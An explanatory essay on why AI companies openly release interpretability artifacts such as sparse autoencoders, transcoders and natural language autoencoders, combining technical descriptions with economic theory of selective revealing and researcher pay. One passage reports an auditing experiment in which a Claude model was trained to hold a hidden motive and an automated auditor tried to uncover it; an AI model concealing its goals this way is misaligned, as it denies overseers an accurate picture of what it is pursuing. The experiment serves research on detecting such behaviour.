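# Why AI developers release interpretability tools and research artifacts openly

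## What developers have released, and the terms needed to describe it

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A language model such as Claude or GPT-4 does arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and the individual steps develop as the model is trained on text rather than being written by engineers. Interpretability researchers build tools to work out what these numbers represent. Since 2024, several AI companies have released such tools for free. Google DeepMind has published two large collections of them under the name Gemma Scope. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has published software for tracing how a model reached an answer. The Chinese technology group Alibaba has published Qwen-Scope, a collection for its Qwen models. OpenAI, Meta and the interpretability startup Goodfire have also released tools.

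Google, Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models and keep the trained parameters private, yet they give competitors and the public interpretability tools that took a lot of computing and expert labour to make. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) has ten authors and reports that making the first Gemma Scope tools took over a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Any explanation has to fit the details of these releases, which vary a good deal.

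An artifact is a reusable research product other than a paper: trained weights, code, data or a hosted tool. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and "parameters" means nearly the same thing. Releasing an artifact means making it available to anyone for free under a stated licence. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, even if the developer does not publish the training data and code.

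Two more terms come from economics. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop others from using. A file of weights on a public website comes close, since downloading it leaves no less for anyone else. A spillover is a benefit from research that goes to people other than the firm that paid for it. Those people can include direct competitors. When Anthropic published its tracing software, its first diagrams of a Gemma model relied on components that Google had trained for Gemma Scope, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

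### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and processes them in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized Alibaba model, the list has 4,096 entries. Many researchers think that a model stores meaningful concepts as directions in this space of numbers, and that each token's list is roughly a sum of a few such directions. However, nobody knows the directions in advance.

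A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find them. It rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large learned set, and then rebuilds the original activity from those features alone. Lieberum and colleagues define it with two equations, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x}(f) = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

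The activation x is a list of n numbers. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned constants, and applies σ, a function that sets most of the results to zero. The output f(x) is a list of M feature strengths, where M is much larger than n. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, which is a column of the matrix W_dec, and sums the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary. During training, they minimise the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty λ for every feature that is not zero.

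A toy case shows why the penalty matters. An activation has two entries, x = (3.2, 3.9), and an SAE has three features whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions and the constants are zero, so the raw scores are 3.2, 3.9 and 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 5.04. If σ sets every score below 4.5 to zero, only the third feature is active. Then f = (0, 0, 5.04), and the decoder returns 5.04 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.02, 4.03), with a squared error of about 0.05. The first two features together could have rebuilt x exactly. But if λ is 0.1, the total loss is 0.2 with those two features and about 0.15 with the third alone, so training favours the single feature. If that feature is active whenever the text mentions dogs, say, a researcher can label it.

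Developers choose σ differently. Google's SAEs use JumpReLU, which learns a separate cut-off for each feature. Alibaba's use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest scores, either 50 or 100, and sets the rest to zero.

An SAE describes what a model represents at one point in its processing, but not how the model gets from there to the next point. A transcoder, which is related to the SAE, learns to imitate a layer's MLP, the block that transforms each token's activation separately. It takes the MLP's input and predicts its output using a few active features, as an SAE does. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that the direct connections between transcoder features become linear if the model's attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) is held fixed. A researcher can then use multiplication and addition to calculate how much each earlier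 feature contributed to a later one.

An attribution graph is a diagram of those contributions for one prompt, showing which features influenced other features and the output. For the question "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", a good graph would show a feature for Texas between the features for Dallas and the answer, Austin. Anthropic, which introduced the method, says these graphs reveal the model's steps only partially. In addition, a transcoder never imitates an MLP perfectly.

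### Feature dictionaries from Google, Alibaba and Goodfire

When Google DeepMind published the first Gemma Scope in 2024, most SAE work on modern models covered a single layer, and much of it used proprietary models that outsiders could not inspect. Gemma Scope covered three places within every layer of two open-weight Gemma 2 models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Lieberum and colleagues count more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 including variants that differ only in how many features they allow to be active. The release also included one set of transcoders, a tutorial and an online demo. The Gemma Scope weights carry the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which allows any use, including commercial use, as long as credit is given. The Gemma 2 models have a separate, custom licence.

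Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers the five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each size exists as a raw pretrained model and as a version tuned for chat, and Google supplied SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all ten models. It also added tools that span layers, because a model can spread one concept across several layers. Crosscoders, which fit a single set of features to four layers at once, are available for every model. Cross-layer transcoders, which do for many layers what a transcoder does for one, are available only for the two smallest sizes. The licence is again CC-BY-4.0. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) calls the suite the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab, to the lab's knowledge. The team's own post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, says that the group had by then "deprioritized fundamental research on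 tools like SAEs" but hoped the suite would still be useful to others.

Alibaba's Qwen team, by contrast, presented SAEs as practical tools for model developers. *Qwen-Scope* (May 2026) comprises 14 groups of SAEs for seven models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. Five are ordinary "dense" models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, and two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token. The SAEs cover every layer, but at one place per layer rather than Google's three, and the release includes no transcoders. The team trained the SAEs on the pretrained versions of six models and on the version of Qwen3.5-27B tuned to follow instructions.

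The Qwen team demonstrates four uses: steering a model's output, finding redundant questions in benchmarks, sorting and generating training data, and correcting unwanted behavior in later training. In one example, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The researchers ranked the active features, found a strong one for Chinese text, suppressed it, and got an answer entirely in English. A company that ships a bilingual model has an obvious reason to care about this, though a single example doesn't establish how often the method works.

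Goodfire studies other companies' models and has no chatbot of its own to protect. It released SAEs for two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and says the same SAEs powered Ember, its programming interface for inspecting and steering models. According to Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, the SAE for the 70B model reads a single layer, and users must accept Meta's licence for Llama 3.3. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) report in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that Goodfire filtered out about 30% of the features from the smaller model's SAE and 3.5% from the larger one's. These figures include both harmful features, mostly graphic descriptions of crime, and "dead" ones, so they don't show how much Goodfire withheld for safety reasons. Safety researchers could ask for the unfiltered versions by email.

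In 2025 Goodfire released two SAEs for R1, the reasoning model of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most independent researchers cannot run a model of that size, so Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* came with databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly, which researchers can consult without running the model.

### Methods and code from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI

Anthropic's main releases have been methods, which it first developed on Claude and then rebuilt for models that outsiders can download. Its researchers drew their early attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On 29 May 2025 the company published Circuit Tracer, a library that lets anyone generate such graphs for open-weight models, change the strength of a feature and see how the output changes. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of the Anthropic Fellows research programme wrote it with two Anthropic researchers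 as mentors. It first supported two small models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, the library later gained support for Qwen3-4B and for cross-layer transcoders, and the non-profit EleutherAI independently wrote a library for the same job.

Meta's release builds directly on Anthropic's. *TopK Transcoder Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* provides the transcoders from a 2025 paper by Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues on checking a model's written reasoning. These transcoders run on a modified copy of Anthropic's Circuit Tracer library, because the original did not yet support that type. Google's transcoders had helped Anthropic launch the library, although all three companies are competitors.

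In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which replace the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of a language model learns to turn an activation into a written description. Another copy learns to turn the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation resembles the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announces the release of training code and the weights of trained NLAs "for several open models", all made by other companies. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, *NLA Models* by the account kitft lists eight files, two each for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The card for one of them, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and names the two public datasets the training data came from.

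The main findings, however, are about Claude. In one test, Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to uncover it. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one. An outsider can try the same method on Llama but cannot repeat that experiment. Anthropic could not easily have made it repeatable, because an NLA consists of altered copies of the model it explains, so publishing one for Claude would come close to publishing Claude.

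Two months later the company did something similar with the Jacobian lens, a technique that finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to use that word later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports experiments on Claude and links to code for the core methods. Outsiders supplied much of the rest. A lens must be fitted to each model separately, and Neuronpedia, on its *jacobian lens* page, offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B, and asks volunteers to contribute more.

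OpenAI similarly did not release the SAE with 16 million features that its researchers trained on GPT-4 for *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They released their code, a visualizer, and SAEs for open models only. In November 2025 another OpenAI team trained small models in which most of the weights are zero, so that the circuit behind a given behaviour can be simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. With *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the team released the weights of all the sparse models in its experiments, the circuits it extracted, and code to display them. The model card, OpenAI's *circuit sparsity*, gives the licence as Apache 2.0. The release is generous, but the models are experimental, and in a post of the same title the team calls such models "extremely expensive to train and deploy". It thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever pretrain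 frontier models this way.

### Openness as six separate choices

Nearly all of these developers use the word "open", but they apply it to different combinations of materials. A firm decides separately whether to publish a paper, the trained weights, the code and the training data, whether to arrange a hosted demo, and what licence to attach. Developers may leave out a component for reasons other than secrecy. Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind interpretability team, said in an online exchange that he didn't think the first Gemma Scope counted as true open source, because his team could not release the data and had not gone to the effort of releasing the code.

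| Release | Paper | Weights | Code | Training data | Hosted demo | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Google, 2024) | Yes | Yes | Tutorial only | No | Yes | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Circuit Tracer (Anthropic, May 2025) | Yes, on the method | Partly; Gemma transcoders are Google's | Yes | Not applicable (a library) | Yes | Announced as open source, no licence named |
| Llama 3.3 70B SAE (Goodfire, 2025) | Research post | Yes, one layer | Example notebooks | Public chat dataset | Yes; Goodfire's own has closed | Llama 3.3 Community License |
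| Llama 3.1 8B transcoders (Meta, 2025) | Yes | Yes | Modified Circuit Tracer | Public dataset | None announced | CC-BY-NC-4.0 |
| Weight-sparse models (OpenAI, Nov 2025) | Yes | Yes | Display and inference code | None announced | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Google, Dec 2025) | Yes | Yes | Tutorial only | Partly; public chat prompts, in-house pretraining text | Yes | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Qwen-Scope (Alibaba, May 2026) | Yes | Yes | Example and demo code | No | For three models | Custom Qwen licence |
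| NLAs (Anthropic, May 2026) | Yes | Yes, for open-weight models | Yes, for training and use | Public datasets | Yes | Apache 2.0 (Qwen version) |

Every artifact in the table was made for either a model that anyone could already download or one that its developer built purely for research. None gives access to the internals of Gemini, Claude or GPT-4, which their developers keep closed.

The training-data column divides the developers differently. Google and Alibaba trained their dictionaries on text from their own pretraining collections, which they do not publish for any purpose. Anthropic's NLA team, Meta's researchers and Goodfire could use public text and name it. The gap at Google and Alibaba is therefore probably due to general secrecy about pretraining data, and it is weak evidence about how either firm regards interpretability. Outsiders can use a Gemma dictionary as it stands,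 but they can't retrain it on the same text, or easily check whether a strange feature reflects the model or a quirk of the dictionary's training text.

Most hosted demos are run by Neuronpedia, a small organisation created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. It now hosts tools from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Goodfire, and Anthropic is one of its funders. Demos let people use these tools without a powerful computer. For the Anthropic NLAs, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes free access to two models, with a default limit of 120 requests an hour for each user. Hosted access can be withdrawn, however. A February 2026 notice on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* states that the company has retired its SAE demo and programming interface, though anyone who saved the weights still has them.

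The licences matter most to people who want to build a business. A startup may use Gemma Scope in a paid product, but Meta's "NC" (non-commercial) licence rules that out. Alibaba's terms are harder to interpret. On the card for one of its SAEs, Qwen forbids using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities", or to produce harmful content that offends against public order or "socialist core values". Violators lose their authorisation automatically, and the project owner has the final say on what the statement means. Many of the uses recommended in the accompanying paper involve changing how a model behaves, so an engineer at another company would have reason to consult a lawyer before trying them.

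## Why a firm would give research away: the economic theory

Firms gave useful knowledge to their competitors long before there was an AI industry. *Cui Bono?* (Alexy, George and Salter, 2013) notes that English ironmakers shared information about their blast furnaces with rivals after 1850. The paper seeks to explain such behaviour because it runs against the usual advice in business strategy, which is to absorb as much outside knowledge as possible and let out as little as possible. Giving knowledge away looks like a mistake because a firm that alone knows how to do something can charge for it or use it to beat competitors.

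### Strategic openness and selective revealing

Strategic openness means giving knowledge away because doing so serves the giver's own interests. An altruistic firm could release the same work, but it would do so even if it expected nothing in return, while a strategically open firm would not. Outsiders can't test what a firm would do in that situation, and many firms probably have both motives.

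Legally required disclosure is a separate matter, because the firm has no choice. The licence on Linux, the free operating system, requires a company that sells devices running a modified version to offer the modified code to whoever receives the devices. If the company also contributes its changes to the public project, that contribution goes beyond the licence and does need an economic explanation. Knowledge can also leak by accident, for example when employees change jobs or a competitor takes a product apart. Alexy and colleagues cite research by Yang and others suggesting that a firm whose knowledge leaks may be more likely to receive valuable knowledge later, but an unplanned benefit can't be the reason for the leak.

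Selective revealing means choosing which parts of one's knowledge to give away and which to keep. Alexy and colleagues, following the innovation researcher Joachim Henkel, require the disclosure to be voluntary, purposeful and irrevocable. The firm must also have been able to keep the knowledge private, and much of the public, including competitors, must gain access to it. The Gemma Scope weights meet this definition, but a demo that runs only on a company's own servers does not, because the company can withdraw it.

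Henkel's *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (2006) measured the practice among firms that build Linux into devices, using a sample of 268. On average, the firms voluntarily released about half of the code they had developed and protected the rest by various means. They also sought and received informal development help from other firms. The share of code released varied widely between firms, and different types of firm had different reasons for releasing it.

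A firm can reveal its solutions or its problems. IBM revealed solutions in 2005, when it let open-source developers use 500 of its valuable patents. Alexy and colleagues attribute this to IBM wanting to sustain open-source software as a collective effort, rather than to altruism. Intel and HP have revealed problems by publishing calls for research that describe difficulties they face and directions they want to explore. University researchers respond with proposals, which give the company a free survey of the field. The company can then fund or hire the people whose ideas it likes best.

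Nearly all the interpretability artifacts described so far are solutions, but a dictionary of features also gives outsiders many problems to work on. Training the SAE determines its features, but someone still has to work out what thousands of them mean.

### How a firm can profit from an idea it does not sell

A complement is a product that becomes more valuable when another product is cheap or widely used. A firm that owns a complement to an idea can make money from the idea without selling it. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to reach ore it could not reach before. Its competitors copy the technique for free, but the company still profits because its own deposits are now worth more. It would typically earn more by charging competitors licence fees, so the example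 shows how a firm can profit while sharing an idea, but not why it would choose sharing over charging.

According to Alexy and colleagues, IBM opened the core of Eclipse, a tool for writing software, to the public, and many companies then stopped developing similar tools and adapted Eclipse instead. Many of them published their adaptations. Eclipse became the standard tool even on platforms controlled by Microsoft and Sun, where IBM previously had almost no presence, and IBM gained a much larger group of users to whom it could sell related products. If IBM had charged for Eclipse, those companies would have had a reason to keep building their own tools.

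The obvious complement to an interpretability tool is the model it explains. Gemma Scope, for example, makes Gemma more useful to researchers. But Gemma is also free, so any revenue has to come from another product, such as cloud computing, and each extra step makes the profit less certain. Goodfire had a more direct route to revenue while its Ember interface was running, because people who liked its free SAE but could not run a 70-billion-parameter model could use Ember instead.

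A firm can also gain from people who give nothing back. Alexy and colleagues argue that outsiders who use released knowledge start working on the firm's problems and pick up its technical language, which makes their later work easier for the firm to use. For example, a doctoral student who learns interpretability on Gemma Scope will probably write about Gemma, in terms of Google's features. Google can use those results directly, whereas it would have to adapt the results of a thesis about Llama. Alexy and colleagues call this "induced isomorphism" because the firm leads others to become more like it.

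Even direct competitors can share technology without a contract. In a mathematical model by Henkel, every firm needs two complementary technologies, but some firms depend more on one and some on the other. Voluntary revealing can then be an equilibrium, meaning that no firm would do better by changing only its own choice. In some cases in the model, compulsory sharing produces better products and higher profits than secrecy does. Anthropic's first attribution graphs for Gemma similarly needed two technologies, Google's transcoders and Anthropic's tracing method, though this doesn't show that either company reasoned as the model describes.

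Bostrom lists several other private incentives for companies to pay for AI research even if they share the results. Doing original research keeps a company's staff skilled enough to understand and use what others discover, which economists call absorptive capacity. Copying also takes time, so the inventor has a head start. The inventor is the first to know that a technology works, and can trade on that knowledge before the market catches up. Talented researchers also prefer employers that let them publish, because publications advertise their skill.

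Most of these reasons explain why firms would still do research in an open industry, not why a firm would choose to be open. A secretive firm also trains its staff by doing research, and it keeps its head start longer. Only recruitment and complementary products like those in the Eclipse case give a firm a reason to share.

In his conclusions, Bostrom adds two benefits that do come from sharing. Managers can compare in-house research with outside standards, and the company can show off its achievements. He leaves such tactical benefits out of his main analysis because he is asking whether openness is good for the world, rather than whether it helps a particular AI group. That analysis also concerns a developer that promptly releases all its relevant code and publishes its ideas freely, which is much more open than a company that releases a dictionary for a small model and keeps its best model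 private.

### What studies of corporate publishing found

Economists and management scholars have studied the papers companies publish far more than the artifacts they release. In *Why do firms publish?*, Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 164 studies of corporate publishing. They read each study sentence by sentence for statements about motives and sorted these into five incentives, which they divided into 17 more specific mechanisms.

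| Incentive to publish | Share of the 164 studies that discuss it | One way it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining outside knowledge and resources | 35.4% | Academics share data and early findings with people they expect to reciprocate |
| Attracting and keeping researchers | 33.5% | Staff build a reputation in their field |
| Building the firm's reputation | 26.8% | Papers show investors and partners what the firm can do |
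| Supporting intellectual property strategy | 20.7% | Rivals find it harder to patent an invention that is already public |
| Supporting commercialization | 17.1% | Published evidence helps to persuade customers and regulators |

The percentages measure how much attention scholars have paid to each motive, not how strongly it moves firms. A study counts towards a motive's share even if it only mentions the motive while citing other work, and it can count towards several shares. Only 95 of the 164 studies mention any incentive. Many of those on intellectual property are models or conceptual arguments about how a firm might behave in a patent race. Rotolo and colleagues warn that the evidence leans towards industries such as drugs, biotechnology and chemicals, and that it can't show how the strength of each incentive varies between industries.

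*Do Firms Publish?* (Camerani, Rotolo and Grassano, 2018), an earlier version of the review, shows how easily the ranking can change. Among its 84 studies that discussed at least one incentive, reputation came second, at 52%, and researchers third, at 43%. Recalculated the same way, as shares of the 95 studies that discuss any incentive, the 2022 figures put researchers second, at about 58%, and reputation third, at about 46%. Companies' motives had presumably not changed much in four years, but the team had searched more widely and sorted the statements again.

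Corporate publishing is common. Camerani and colleagues studied the 2,500 companies that invested most in research and development in 2013, and found that 84% of them had an author on at least one scientific publication between 2011 and 2015. Together they contributed to about 314,000 publications, not far below the output of all French academic institutions in the same years. About 58% of the companies' publications had an academic co-author. The top 1% of publishing companies contributed to about a third of the total.

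Software and computer services had the lowest share of companies that publish of the 20 sectors, at 58.6%. Camerani and colleagues note that conference papers and software matter more than journal articles in that sector. Their database is therefore least informative about the kind of company that now releases interpretability tools.

The five incentives also fit those tools unevenly. The review treats setting technical standards only as one mechanism under reputation, though it could matter a great deal for an SAE format or a tracing library. It places goodwill with regulators under commercialization, where the typical case is a drug company seeking approval for a product, but Google doesn't need a regulator to approve a feature dictionary before it can sell access to Gemini. The patent motive explains even less. A paper describing a method is enough to stop a rival from patenting it, so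 that motive gives a firm no reason to also publish trained weights.

Studies that look beyond papers produce a different list of motives. *Why firms give away free knowledge?*, from the Queensland University of Technology, describes a questionnaire scale for measuring why firms reveal knowledge of any kind for free. Its five factors are seeking complementary capabilities, spreading a product, strategic spillovers, enhancing a product, and creating things jointly with other firms. Hiring is not among them, although it comes second in the review of papers. The motives a study finds depend on whether it asks about papers, where researchers' careers matter, or about products. Interpretability artifacts are partly papers and partly products, so both lists are needed to explain their release.

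### The decision to release something that already exists

Suppose that a company has already trained a set of SAEs for its own use and is deciding whether to publish them. It should release them, on purely selfish grounds, if

$$H + S + R + P + G > C + L_{\text{rivals}} + L_{\text{misuse}}$$

The terms on the left are the gains: H from hiring, S from making the company's methods a standard, R from research that outsiders do, P from public reputation and G from goodwill with regulators. On the right, C is the cost of preparing the release and supporting its users. The two L terms are the expected losses from helping rivals and from misuse, each equal to the probability of harm multiplied by its size.

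Each term stands for the difference that the release makes. If a paper about the SAEs would attract the same job applicants, then releasing the weights adds nothing to H. Because a good reputation helps with hiring, the motives also overlap, and the company has to avoid counting the same benefit twice. The cost of training the SAEs is left out because the company has already spent the money and can't get it back by keeping them private. That cost does count in full when the company decides whether to fund the research.

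The following numbers are invented. In the base case, the company thinks there is a 5% chance that the release will help a rival enough to cost it $6 million, which gives an expected loss of $300,000. It puts the chance of serious misuse at 1% and the damage at $10 million, which gives an expected loss of $100,000.

| Term | Base case | Release more useful to rivals | A paper alone attracts the same recruits |
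|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Standards | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Outside research | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Reputation | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Goodwill | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total gains** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **600** |
| Preparation and support | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Expected loss to rivals | 300 | 900 | 300 |
| Expected loss from misuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Total costs** | **650** | **1,250** | **650** |
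| **Balance** | **+350** | **−250** | **−50** |

In the base case, the company releases the SAEs. In the next column, the SAEs are more revealing, perhaps because they describe the company's best model, and the chance of helping a rival is 15% instead of 5%. That change alone leads the company to keep them, because it breaks even when the chance is about 11%. In the last column, the chance is back at 5%, but the balance is again negative because the company would have published a paper anyway, and the paper would have brought in the same recruits.

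So a company can value openness highly and still keep a particular artifact private. A single release or refusal is therefore weak evidence of which term was decisive. An outsider learns more by comparing releases that differ mainly in one respect.

Preparing a release costs money even if nobody builds on it, and the loss to rivals is especially hard to estimate. In *Performance Consequences of Selective Revealing*, Alexy, Hausberg and Spaeth simulated firms that reveal knowledge and competitors that copy it. The better the competitors were at copying, and at predicting how the copied knowledge would affect their own results, the more likely they were to overtake the revealing firm. Revealing was clearly beneficial in other simulated cases, but any benefit depended on volunteers who improved the revealing firm's products.

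In principle, a firm could even gain an advantage over rivals by giving research away. Alexy and colleagues suggest that a firm might publish something it considers a dead end and hope that competitors waste effort on it. Google's team had already cut back its basic research on SAEs when it released Gemma Scope 2, but it probably wasn't trying to mislead rivals, because it disclosed the cutback in the post announcing the suite.

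Real companies are unlikely to fill in a table like this one. *The emergence of openness* (2014) traces how makers of components for embedded Linux devices began to give up some of their intellectual property rights. They first did so because customers demanded it. Some then learned that giving up rights could be good for business, and openness spread until firms were competing on it. AI developers may have become open in a similar way, through habit and imitation as much as by forecasting the benefits. The inequality still describes whether a release benefits the firm, even if nobody calculated it beforehand.

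### Where artifacts differ from papers

C is larger for code than for papers, which need little maintenance once published. A software library breaks when other software changes, and its users want it to work with new models. This gives companies an innocent reason to leave code out of a release, as Google did with the first Gemma Scope.

Outsiders can take over some of the cost, as they did for Henkel's Linux firms and as Neuronpedia does by hosting demos. Trained weights need much less upkeep than a library because they don't change. A researcher can still load a 2024 dictionary for the 2024 model it describes.

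People can use an artifact without understanding how its makers produced it. A competitor who reads a paper still has to reproduce the work, and Bostrom's head start depends on that delay, whereas a finished dictionary can be downloaded in minutes. Even so, a paper often helps a competitor more than an artifact does. A paper on training SAEs explains a method that OpenAI could apply to its own models, while the Gemma Scope weights describe only Gemma. A university group can read the paper but may not be able to afford the computing needed to apply the method. Once the paper is out, releasing the weights as well therefore helps academics much more than rivals. Code is a partial exception because it can save a competitor real engineering work, as Anthropic's library presumably did for Meta.

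Releasing an artifact also affects a firm's reputation differently from publishing a paper. Rotolo and colleagues explain that a good journal vouches for a firm's work by accepting it after expert review. Users can test a dictionary themselves, so nobody has to vouch for it, and this makes a good artifact more convincing than a paper and a poor one more embarrassing.

A release that works with only one model limits the firm's gains as well as its losses. Google could not reuse Gemma Scope on Gemma 3, so it had to train a new suite, and the older one will lose many of its users as researchers move to newer models. A paper on the method would stay useful for longer.

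The tie also helps explain why companies release artifacts for open models. Alexy and colleagues predict that firms will reveal more when their knowledge is modular, that is, when they can separate what they give away from what they keep. Google can publish everything it knows about Gemma's features without publishing Gemini. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 is harder to separate. Its weights would be of little use to outsiders, who would need GPT-4's activations to run it, and OpenAI does not provide those. The weights would still disclose something about GPT-4, because the dimensions of an SAE's matrices show how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. OpenAI would gain little from releasing the SAE, and the loss to rivals would be somewhat larger than for a Gemma SAE. The inequality therefore predicts OpenAI's decision to release SAEs only for open models.

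Finally, an artifact influences what its users work on next. Hundreds of free, ready-made SAEs, for example, give a student a good reason to study SAEs rather than something else. In *Open disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani report experimental evidence that sharing intermediate solutions, instead of waiting until the work is complete, steers others efficiently towards improving existing approaches. But people also experimented less and searched a narrower range of ideas. A firm that has invested in an approach may welcome this effect. It both helps and harms the field, and the harm is greater if the approach has serious flaws.

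## Hiring and keeping researchers

Hiring was the largest gain in the invented example above, but that gain fell to zero once a paper alone could attract the same recruits. The argument for hiring as a motive is that researchers want people outside their company to see their work. Few people can do interpretability research well, and several companies compete for them. A company that lets its staff release their work can therefore hire better researchers for the same pay, or equally good ones for less.

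The claim about competition is the easiest to accept. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe reached a $324 million settlement in a lawsuit alleging that they had conspired not to recruit one another's employees, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Are You Making Your Employees Attractive to Competitors?*. Anthropic has said that AI safety research, which includes interpretability, needs a broader pool of researchers, and it pays newcomers to enter the field. It is less clear that researchers would accept lower pay for openness, or that they care about released tools as well as papers.

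### How much pay scientists give up in order to publish

The best-known evidence comes from biology. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship and looking for long-term jobs. Stern compared the offers that each person received, using 164 offers to 66 people who had more than one. Comparing salaries across people would be misleading, because the most able scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom to publish.

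When Stern compared offers across different people, science-oriented employers seemed to pay slightly more, though the difference could have been chance. Among offers to the same person, they paid about 17% less (−0.19 on a logarithmic scale), which *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Williams, 2015), reports as about 20%. The result was similar when Stern left out academic jobs. But "science-oriented" covered not only permission to publish but also how strongly the employer encouraged publishing and whether the scientist could continue existing projects, and these features tended to go together.

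Openness can affect pay in two opposite ways. If scientists enjoy open science, an open firm can pay them less. If open science makes them more productive, they can bargain for more. Stern's model combines the two:

$$w = \gamma\beta_0 + \gamma(\varphi\beta_s - \alpha_s)\,SCI$$

The wage is w, the scientist's ability is γ, and SCI is 1 at an open firm and 0 at a closed one. A unit of ability is worth β₀ to any firm and an extra β_s to an open one. The scientist receives a share φ of that extra value and also values openness itself at α_s per unit of ability.

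Suppose a scientist would earn $100,000 at a closed firm. Open science would make the scientist's work worth $25,000 more, and the scientist would receive 40% of that gain, or $10,000. The scientist also values openness at $30,000. An open firm would then pay $100,000 + $10,000 − $30,000 = $80,000. It would save $20,000 in salary and get $25,000 more in output, minus the cost of running an open laboratory. The pay gap is smaller than the $30,000 that openness is worth to the scientist. If the productivity gain were larger, an open firm could even pay more than a closed one and still benefit from openness, so high salaries at an open company don't rule out hiring as a motive for openness.

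People also differ widely in how much they value publishing. For *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), Sauermann and Roach surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral students who were about to enter the job market. The students considered hypothetical jobs that differed in pay and in whether they could publish. The median student wanted 18% more salary to take a job without publishing, but 24% put no value on publishing, according to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015). Among the students most likely to go into industrial research, over a third would give up publishing for no extra pay. A few students would refuse a job without publishing at almost any salary.

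A secretive company can avoid much of the extra cost by hiring people who don't mind secrecy. There may be plenty of them. In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) found that students who prefer industry have a weaker "taste for science" and care more about salary than those who prefer academia. But students who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing, and they were also more expensive to hire when publishing was allowed. Openness therefore seems more useful for attracting strong researchers than for saving on salaries.

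Any saving may also be temporary. Williams points out that Stern's biologists might have wanted publications to help them get their next job, rather than out of love for science. Sauermann and Roach warn in *The Price of Silence*, an earlier version of their work, that people who publish for this reason may later demand higher pay or leave. Rotolo and colleagues cite a consistent finding from the biopharmaceutical industry, where a study found that laboratory staff who published more received larger bonuses.

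### Whether the findings apply to AI companies

Neither study looked at AI laboratories, where pay is far higher. Even trainees in Anthropic's Fellows programme, described below, receive $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 over a full year. How well the findings apply to these laboratories depends on whether researchers would give up a percentage of their salary for openness or a fixed sum.

Suppose a company employs ten interpretability researchers at $500,000 each. If they resemble Sauermann and Roach's median student and value publishing as a percentage of their pay, a ban on publishing would cost the company 18% of their salaries, or $900,000 a year. If each instead values publishing at a fixed $18,000, or 18% of a $100,000 salary, the ban would cost $180,000. The higher estimate is more plausible if abler scientists value openness more, but that is an assumption of Stern's model, not a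 finding. Both estimates are for a complete ban. A company that publishes papers and withholds only the trained weights restricts its staff much less, and they would presumably want much less in return.

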